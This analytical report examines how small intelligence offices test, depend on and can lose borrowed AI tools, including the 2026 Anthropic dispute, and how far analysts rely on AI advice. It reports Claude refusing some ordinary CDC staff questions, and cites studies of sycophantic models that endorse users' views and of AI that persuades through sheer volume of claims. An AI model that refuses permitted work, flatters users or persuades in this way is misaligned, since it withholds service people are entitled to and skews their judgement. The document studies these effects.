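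Rules on known failures apply mostly within the agency that owns the tool. Each element must tell users how to report poor performance and must respond to inaccurate output. For systems that contractors develop, deploy or use, ODNI's chief AI officer must set up a way to share information about safety, security and trustworthiness across the community. A provider may waive some of the minimum risk practices for a tool, but it must notify the chief AI officer within three days, and the officer passes the waiver to ODNI's civil liberties staff. The directive does not require anyone to tell the offices that borrow the tool.

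The provider of a shared assistant probably keeps usage logs. ODNI's security directive has a category for systems that people outside the owner's network can reach, which would cover many shared assistants. If such a system records what each user does, assessors must check that the records would meet the needs of security investigators looking for leaks and insider threats. A receiving office could use the same records to see which questions its analysts ask and how often they rephrase them or give up, but the directive does not require the provider to share the records for that purpose.

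An office that borrows a tool may have no legal duty to track its performance. U.S. Congress told the head of each element to track and evaluate "procured and element-developed" AI, which, read literally, excludes tools the element neither bought nor developed. A similar gap appeared at the Energy Department's intelligence office. The 2023 law requires an element's head, before signing a software contract, to certify that the product is the latest version and that the element has looked for better ones. Energy officials told the Department of Energy OIG that the requirement did not apply because they developed all their systems in-house and had no such contracts. They were using other agencies' AI at the time. The requirement would also not apply to an office that only borrows its tools.

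ODNI's AI directive closes much of the gap on paper. It covers AI that an element uses as well as AI it develops or acquires, and it requires each element to have a process for ensuring that a reused tool suits the element's own use case. This is the clearest statement in the rules that the provider's vetting isn't enough. It also makes the receiving office responsible for vetting the tool, though the office may have nobody with experience of doing so.

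### A small test on the office's own questions

A small office would test an AI tool less well than the CIA does, because it has fewer engineers, fewer users to report problems and no specialists in attacking software. It might reject a good tool because of chance results on a few questions, or approve a bad one. On this view, the office should trust the CIA's judgement and spend its analysts' time on analysis.

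The office has no reason to repeat the CIA's tests for security or for rare failures that appear only after thousands of uses. But its analysts know what a correct answer looks like on the office's own material, which the CIA's testers usually don't. The office needs only a small test that uses this knowledge.

For a triage tool, analysts could take 100 reports that the tool flagged and mark which ones are relevant. If 15 are, the true share is probably between 9 and 23 percent. That range is wide, but it is far below the provider's 82 percent. To estimate how much the tool misses, the office could run it on 60 reports that its past products cited. If the tool flags 54 of them, it probably finds between 80 and 95 percent of such reports. It may find a smaller share of all relevant reports, since analysts had already managed to find these. Checking a random sample of unflagged reports would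 achieve little. In the earlier example, only ten of the 9,415 unflagged reports are relevant, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them.

An assistant that answers questions from a document store needs a different test. Forty questions that the office has already answered from its own files would be a reasonable start. They should include:

- ordinary questions of the kind analysts ask every week;
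- questions on which one report contradicts the others, to see whether the search finds it;
- questions that the files cannot answer, to see whether the assistant admits this or makes something up;
- questions that depend on the office's jargon, on spellings of foreign names, or on a source's stated doubts.

Two analysts should score each answer separately, checking that the cited passages support it, that it leaves out no important report, and that it keeps the sources' uncertainty. The office should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, and have a colleague answer some of the questions in the usual way for comparison. It should ask the tool several of the questions more than once, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. The office should also record the model version and the date, and keep the questions private so it can reuse them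 after the tool changes.

If checking a flag takes three minutes and scoring an answer takes 45 minutes, the scoring takes about 65 hours of analysts' time. Even a small office can spare that much time, at least for a tool it plans to use every day.

If the assistant makes no serious error in 40 test answers, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 7 percent. The test also covers only finding and summarizing, so it cannot show whether the assistant gives good advice on what a foreign leader intends.

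Access may be harder to arrange than the scoring. The office would have to put its own documents into the provider's system, which the rules on sensitive case files may forbid. ODNI also bars staff from using malicious techniques against an element's AI, even in a test, unless the element's chief AI officer approves in advance. The office would need that approval, and perhaps the provider's, to test whether a planted document could mislead the assistant.

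In the fiscal 2026 law, Congress directed the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards and benchmarks for common uses of AI (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). Its examples are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, all of which have right answers. The list is not exhaustive, so the standards could also cover summaries and answers from a document store. The same section requires standards for secure computing environments where elements of the community can test models before acquiring them. A shared environment would spare a small office the cost of its own servers, if borrowing a tool counts as acquiring it.

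## What happens when a provider withdraws, changes or restricts a tool

An office controls a tool if it decides whether the tool stays available, which version runs and which tasks it may do. Testing a borrowed tool can show an office how good it is, but doesn't give the office that control. The DEA's intelligence office, for example, could know the exact error rate of its one borrowed tool and still lose it next week. An office can also control a tool without knowing much about its quality, as the CIA would if it owned a summarizer that nobody had tested.

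### How a receiving office loses control

How suddenly an agency can lose access to a model depends on where the model runs. A company can immediately cut off an agency that sends questions to the company's servers, but a copy of the model on a network the agency controls will keep working. Claude, Anthropic's model, is closer to the second case for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. An office that gets the model through another agency could still lose it, because that agency might close outside accounts to save money or contain a security breach.

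A provider may also serve its own analysts first. Suppose a shared assistant can answer 12,000 questions an hour. In a crisis, the providing agency's 3,000 analysts and the receiving office's 60 each want to ask six questions in the same hour, for a total of 18,360. If the provider serves its own staff first, they use all the capacity and the small office gets nothing, even though answering all 360 of its questions would take only 3 percent of capacity. Crises tend to raise demand at every agency at once. Treasury analysts would most need help tracing an invader's money in the same week that CIA analysts were asking about the invasion.

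Companies also replace their models. According to the California court, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before approving it for use. A receiving office might learn of the change only when the answers start to look different. Its own earlier test results would be out of date, and instructions its analysts had refined over months might work less well. The new model could be better on average but worse on the office's own material.

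A contract can restrict how people use a model, and training can make the model itself refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused to answer some of its staff's questions. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An analyst in a receiving office who got such a refusal might not know whether to complain to the agency or the company.

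Contract limits can affect an agency that borrows a tool more than the agency that signed the contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, describes a contract then being finalized that would bar the model from processing Americans' data. The NSA's main work is foreign, so it may be able to accept that limit. If it lent the same tool to the DEA's intelligence office, the clause would probably prevent the office from using it on many of the DEA's investigative files, which are bound to name Americans.

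Finally, a government can ban a supplier, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026. An office can then lose a tool that works well, even if the company and the agency providing it both want to continue.

### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

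In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its contracts. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

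Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal decisions followed on 3 March.

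### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
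| First ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March 2026 | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Her evidence included an email that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after signing a memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat. In the email, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here". Her ruling also covered orders by the Treasury,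 State, Energy and Homeland Security departments to stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit read its statute more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not interfere with a deployed model. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

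The California court had treated similar incidents as minor. The CDC's problem involved a commercial model, and Anthropic had dealt with it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation an executive had asked about. The courts disagreed more about how much risk the law lets the Pentagon refuse to accept than about what had happened.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. As of December 2026, the court appears not to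 have ruled on the request, and the second designation appears to remain in force.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how its forces use what they buy. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and voters can replace the president who commands it but not Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own forbidden uses, officers would have to work under many different private rules and might run into one during an operation. Commanders can't sensibly plan around having to call a supplier for an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to do this, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits.

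Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still do serious harm. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A supplier can decline work it thinks is wrong as long as the customer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

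The effect of a provider's refusal depends largely on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Scientific American reported that until recently Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running in the Pentagon's classified environment, although Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. A refusal from the only supplier works much like a veto, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop depending on Anthropic, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to order the Treasury to stop using Claude, since the Treasury was not asking to use it for autonomous weapons.

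The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court's account of the negotiations mentions only the two uses that Anthropic refused, neither of which is strategic analysis. An analyst studying Beijing's intentions could therefore lose Claude because of a dispute about weapons and domestic surveillance, even though the company's terms allowed the analyst's work.

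### What intelligence users lost

The Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments all contain intelligence offices. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the models were gone from its systems by the end of that week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. The court record covers these departments' systems generally and does not separately describe those of their intelligence offices. The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI when auditors examined it in 2024, so the ban may not have affected it.

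The closest public parallel to a providing agency is the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the rest of the government. After Trump's order, it told agencies that USAi, its shared AI platform, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The order allowed six months for agencies like the Pentagon, but agencies that reached Claude through USAi got no transition. A receiving office would also get no transition if its provider complied at once.

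Some offices may not have known that the ban affected them. FedScoop found that the Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through a product from Andesite AI, which got the model from Amazon's cloud service. Other agencies' public AI inventories could list such a tool under the cloud provider without mentioning Claude. If an intelligence office borrowed a tool built this way, there would be four organizations between its analysts and the model's weights: the agency that lent the tool, the vendor, the cloud company and Anthropic.

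The large intelligence agencies did better at keeping access, though not consistently. After the designation, an unnamed official said that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which relays Axios. That claim is broad and thinly sourced, but the evidence about the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, is more specific. In April, news outlets reported that the agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

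The NSA's need for Anthropic's Mythos model led the government to plan an exception to its ban on the company. The Decoder reports that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos also runs on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The planned contract left out the "any lawful use" clause, even though the government had banned Anthropic for refusing that clause, which had derailed its talks with the Pentagon. The NSA is one of the government's largest intelligence agencies, and an office of 60 analysts would be unlikely to get a similar exception.

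These accounts suggest that heavy users found it hard to stop using Claude. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. None of the accounts describes an assessment that was delayed or made worse because an analyst had lost access to Claude.

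### Allied services and American models

A foreign intelligence service that relies on an American model also depends on the US government, which can stop the company from supplying the model. US authorities blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns and then allowed limited access, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore the model to selected organizations. If parts of the NSA could lose the model this way, so could a small allied service, which would have less influence in Washington to get it back.

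New Zealand's services, for example, could depend on American AI by buying it from a company or by using a system that a larger partner runs. If they bought it directly, an order from Washington to the company could cut them off. If they used a partner's system, they could also lose access because the partner needed the capacity or had agreed to terms that did not suit New Zealand's law. The Pentagon's democratic argument does not reassure them, because New Zealanders don't vote in American elections. For an allied government, that argument is a reason to keep some capacity of its own. The Mythos episode shows that such dependence would be risky, but it does not show how many allied services depend on American AI in this way.

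### Remedies a small office can afford

Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, warned in April 2026 about the "whims of a single company". The obvious response is to use several suppliers, so that an agency can switch models if one company withdraws or the government bans it. Bans on other companies may also become more likely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the September ruling could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

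Switching models is easy only for an agency that has prepared for it. The second model needs its own security approval, its own tests and staff who know its faults. Much of that work is the same for 60 analysts as for 3,000, so a small office does much better if its provider keeps a second supplier for everyone. Switching also requires several good suppliers to stay in business. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* warned that a serious loss of revenue or investment could make it hard for Anthropic to keep developing its models. That seems unlikely for a company that went public in November at almost $2 trillion, but the same treatment could ruin a smaller one.

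An agency can instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't take back the agency's copy or replace it without the agency's agreement, but the agency has to supply its own chips, engineers and security. If even the NSA is short of chips, a small office has little chance of running a strong model alone, although its provider could keep one in reserve for all its users. An open-weight model also doesn't protect an agency from a government order. Agencies had to stop using Anthropic's models when the president told them to, even though Anthropic could not switch off the models it had deployed.

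Contract terms cost less than a second system. An agency can require a company to give several months' notice before it retires a model or changes its terms, and to keep the old version available while users test the new one. The receiving office can then ask the providing agency for a written agreement of its own. The most useful terms would be:

- notice of any change of model, supplier or terms of use, passed on as soon as the provider receives it;
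- a period in which the old and new models run side by side;
- a small reserved share of capacity in a crisis, which would be 3 percent in the earlier example;
- the name of the underlying model and a copy of the restrictions on its use;
- the right to take away the office's own documents, saved instructions and past answers if access ends.

The provider gives up little by agreeing to these terms, so even an office with no bargaining power might get them. Negotiating them would take some staff time, and the Treasury's office told its auditors that it lacked people to manage agreements with AI suppliers. An agreement between two agencies is also hard to enforce. If the CIA needed the reserved capacity in a war, the Treasury's office could complain but probably couldn't make the CIA give it back.

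A small office therefore also needs a way to work without the tool. Its analysts could do one week's triage by hand every few months, which would maintain the skill and show how many more hours the work takes. The office could also decide in advance which products it would drop if the tool suddenly became unavailable, since 60 people who rely on an assistant may not be able to produce everything without it. These preparations take some of the analysts' time but no new money, and they are the only remedy here that still works when the government itself orders the tool switched off.

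## When analysts trust an AI tool too much or too little

An analyst with an AI assistant decides many times a day whether to accept, check or ignore its answers. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output more often than its accuracy on the task warrants, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it too often by the same standard. Researchers usually call these habits automation bias and algorithm aversion. Because both depend on the tool's accuracy, an analyst's acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the analyst relies on it too much or too little.

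Suppose an analyst faces 200 yes-or-no questions and would get 70 percent right working alone. On one kind of question, such as whether a report refers to a particular ship, her tool is right 80 percent of the time. On another, such as whether a source is sincere, it is right only 55 percent of the time. If her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, she can expect these results:

| What the analyst does | Right answers with the 80 percent tool | Right answers with the 55 percent tool |
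|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 140 | 140 |
| Always accepts the tool's answer | 160 | 110 |
| Investigates every disagreement and settles three in four correctly | 169 | 149 |

If the analyst always accepts the tool's answer, she gets 20 more questions of the first kind right and 30 fewer of the second. Investigating every disagreement works best for both kinds, but she would have to look into 76 disagreements on the first and 96 on the second, and she may have time for only ten.

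An office can't tell whether its analysts rely too much on an AI tool until it knows how accurate the tool is on the task. It can measure accuracy on triage with a small test of its own. But nobody has an accuracy figure for judgements about whether Beijing will attack Taiwan, so nobody can show that an analyst who accepts the AI's estimate trusts it too much. Experiments on reliance mostly use tasks with known answers, and many of those tasks are very different from strategic analysis.

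### What people do when an AI contradicts them

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

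Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, while people with more knowledge learn its limits. That may be right, but the measure counts good and bad changes of answer together, even though a participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the AI well.

A later experiment measured too much and too little trust separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered cases in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these cases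 and the survey group in 9 percent. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of cases and the survey group in 45.1 percent.

The cadets wrongly rejected the AI's advice 229 times and wrongly followed it 20 times. These counts don't show that distrust is the bigger problem in intelligence offices, because the experimenters assigned right and wrong recommendations at random. The advice was therefore probably right only about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Any cadet who noticed this would have been sensible to ignore the advice.

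Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more over-reliance errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate how often people would follow the rare mistakes of a good tool, such as an assistant that was right about an analyst's last fifty reports.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) as when they described it as still being tested (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. That should worry a receiving office, whose analysts may know only that a larger agency has vetted their tool.

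West Point cadets are future officers rather than analysts, and recognizing a wing shape in ten seconds is very different from spending two weeks working out what a government intends.

### Half an hour with fifty news articles

A German experiment came much closer to analysts' work. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested 29 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and security studies. Each soldier had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had software with AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, and the other 15 had a keyword search. The answer key came from seven experienced military analysts, who did the same task without AI or a time limit and took nearly four hours on average.

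The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. They did better mainly on questions with factual answers, such as what weapons the United States used when it struck back. On questions that required a longer argument from ambiguous material, the researchers found no significant benefit, although with 29 people they could easily have missed a modest one.

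The probability result also calls for caution, because an answer can agree with seven experts and still be wrong about a disputed event. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Today's language models are much stronger than those available when the researchers built the tool, so newer tools may not share its weakness on ambiguous questions.

The soldiers were at least training for this kind of work, and their task included contradictory sources and a deadline. But the task took half an hour rather than weeks and used only public articles. The results fit a cautious view that AI helps most with finding facts in strategic analysis, and has not yet been shown to improve the judgements based on them.

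### Why analysts accept a draft without checking it

Readers tend to treat clear writing as a sign of clear thinking. This is reasonable with a human author, since someone who writes three lucid pages on Iran's budget has usually studied it. But a language model writes just as fluently when it has no evidence, so readers can't judge its analysis by how clearly it is written.

The most relevant data come from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international contest. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point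 scale.

The experts in this experiment tried to persuade ordinary survey participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can talk an expert out of an opinion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Specialists might therefore resist better, but the difference is small and is little evidence of how someone who has studied one country for 20 years would respond.

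The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made so many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

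This AI had instructions to persuade, unlike an analyst's assistant. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But an intelligence assessment may reach a minister the same afternoon, before the effect has had time to fade.

Checking also takes longer when a draft makes many claims. If an analyst needs three minutes to trace a claim to its source, 37 claims take almost two hours, while accepting the draft takes a few seconds. She will probably check four or five claims and hope the rest are right. If checking everything takes longer than writing the paper herself, the tool saves time only when she leaves most of the draft unchecked.

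Some intelligence professionals argue that a language model influences the result even if the analyst checks every claim, because it helps frame the question before there are any claims to check. Suppose a government dismisses a general, and the model's first draft considers two explanations, corruption and disloyalty. The analyst may correct the draft's account of both and never consider that the general might have been ill. A human colleague can also frame a problem too narrowly, but a model can do it at every stage of every paper. On this view, the model becomes a co-author, and the analyst judges its reasoning instead of doing her own.

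This argument draws on theories of how people think with the help of colleagues and tools, not on trials with analysts. It is plausible, and a fairly cheap experiment could test it. Researchers could ask half of a group to list possible explanations before reading an AI draft and the other half to do so afterwards, then compare the lists.

The same critics worry that analysts will lose skills. Junior analysts learn partly by writing weak drafts and arguing about them with a senior colleague, and they get less of this practice if the model writes the draft. No one appears to have published measurements of this effect in an intelligence office. If the effect is real, it could also be hard to notice. If the analyst in the earlier example lost practice and her own accuracy fell from 70 to 50 percent, she would do better accepting every answer from the 55 percent tool than working alone. Her heavy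 reliance would then be justified, but only because she had become worse at her job.

### When the tool agrees with the question

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. In analysis, this could mean accepting whatever a question assumes. If an analyst asks "Why has Tehran decided to build a bomb?", a sycophantic model will explain a decision that Tehran may not have made. Document search can make this worse, because software that looks for passages similar to the question will tend to find reports that discuss such a decision.

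One question in the German experiment was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike on Syria. None had, but the AI search gave a wrong answer. Nitzl and colleagues attribute the error to the model's tendency to find a passage that could answer any question. This fault is different from flattery but misleads the analyst in the same way.

The best measurements of sycophancy concern private life. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put personal questions to 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

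In another experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher.

Quarrels between friends are very different from foreign policy, but both often lack an agreed right answer that would expose flattery. Newer models may behave differently from the ones in this study. The finding about trust is the most troubling for an agency. If analysts react as these participants did, an agency that chooses between two tools by asking them which they prefer may end up with the more sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies face a similar problem, because training a model on users' approval can make it more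 sycophantic.

Sycophancy matters most when a policymaker already has a preferred answer. Suppose a minister believes that a rival government is about to fall, and his staff ask an AI tool for signs of its collapse. A sycophantic tool lists eleven, but it might have listed as many signs of stability if they had asked for those. An analyst who knows what the minister thinks may unintentionally phrase her questions to favour his view, and the answer then looks like support from a neutral source. A human analyst who changes her assessment to please a minister may at least know that she is doing it, and a colleague may object.

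The minister's staff could also ask an assistant and have its agreement within a minute, while the intelligence office was still drafting its dissent. Nobody appears to have tested this with policymakers or analysts, and the argument assumes that the sycophancy seen in private quarrels carries over to affairs of state. An analyst can partly protect herself by asking each important question both ways. If the tool produces equally strong cases for collapse and for stability, its agreement with either is very weak evidence.

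### The cost of refusing a good tool

Analysts can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) suggested five reasons why foreign policy analysts might be reluctant to use algorithmic forecasting tools. Analysts may doubt that the tools are accurate, find them too awkward for real-time reporting, distrust methods they don't understand, or see little use for precise probabilities in high-stakes decisions. Bureaucratic politics may also discourage use. These are hypotheses, and each would need a different response. For example, an office could make a tool easier to use, but that would not help if its readers don't want numbers.

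Studies of the general public have produced mixed results. In the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation*, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper on business decisions by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites other research suggesting that people punish algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes. Both could be true, since an office might welcome a new tool and then abandon it after one embarrassing error, even if its analysts make the same error more often.

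What analysts say about AI may not show how they will use it. Researchers consulted ten intelligence analysts with government or military experience for *SmartBook* (2023), a system that drafts situation reports, and found that they did not hold AI to a higher standard than a human colleague. But Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that although people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

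Some sceptics within the profession accept AI for summaries and other routine work, but not for the questions policymakers care about most. They argue that these questions depend on intentions, for which the evidence is incomplete and contradictory. They add that opponents plant false information, and that experienced analysts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They therefore expect a system that learns from regularities to do worst on surprises, which intelligence services exist to warn about.

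They were writing in early 2024 about much weaker models. The point about deception still holds, because even an excellent model can draw the wrong conclusion from forged reports, as an excellent analyst can. The claim that AI can't handle uncertain political questions is now harder to defend. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. The win may be partly luck, and a seasonal contest is limited to questions that resolve within months. But forecasting real events is much closer to strategic analysis than identifying aircraft is, and an office that dismisses all AI forecasts may now be giving up accuracy.

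It is hard to say how much, because intelligence reports usually express their forecasts in words rather than numbers. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, which pooled human forecasts. To make the comparison, five analysts had to read the reports and estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate, but Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*.

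Comparing AI forecasts with finished assessments would run into the same difficulty. A fairer trial would give working analysts and an AI system the same questions and the same secret reporting, and ask both for numerical forecasts. It would also include analysts who could see the AI's forecast before settling on their own, since an office would use the tool that way. No such trial appears to be public as of December 2026.

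### What trials suggest about the remedies

One common proposal is that analysts should write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, yet some still followed wrong advice and many rejected correct advice. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether the order helped. Writing down a judgement first might even encourage people to defend it.

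The practice is probably still worthwhile for an assessment's main conclusions. It takes a few minutes and stops the model's draft from being the first thing the analyst reads. It also leaves a record, so when questions are later answered, the office can count how often its analysts changed their minds after reading the AI's view and how often they were right to change them.

Showing sources is another popular remedy. The German tool gave references with its answers, but the soldiers who had it also had the other AI functions, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the references. References help only if users open them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. Simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little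 about AI. Links under a paragraph could do the same by making it look as if somebody had already checked it.

The main evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce over-reliance, but said cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment compared the cadets with the public and did not assign anyone to be trained. The cadets took part three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52 percent.

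Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They estimated that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, so skill at spotting planes does not fully explain the gap. Knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors in this analysis either, so it is doubtful that lessons about AI caused the gap. It could come from the cadets' general military education or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

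A one-day course in AI could also make a wary beginner too trusting. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change their answers on its advice, although their knowledge may not be the reason. An agency could find out by training a randomly chosen half of its analysts first, then giving both halves the same AI answers, some of them wrong.

Some of the professionals who worry about framing also want agencies to require structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, on 50 working British analysts, none of whom used AI. The analyst lists hypotheses along the top of a grid and evidence down the side, scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis,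 and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

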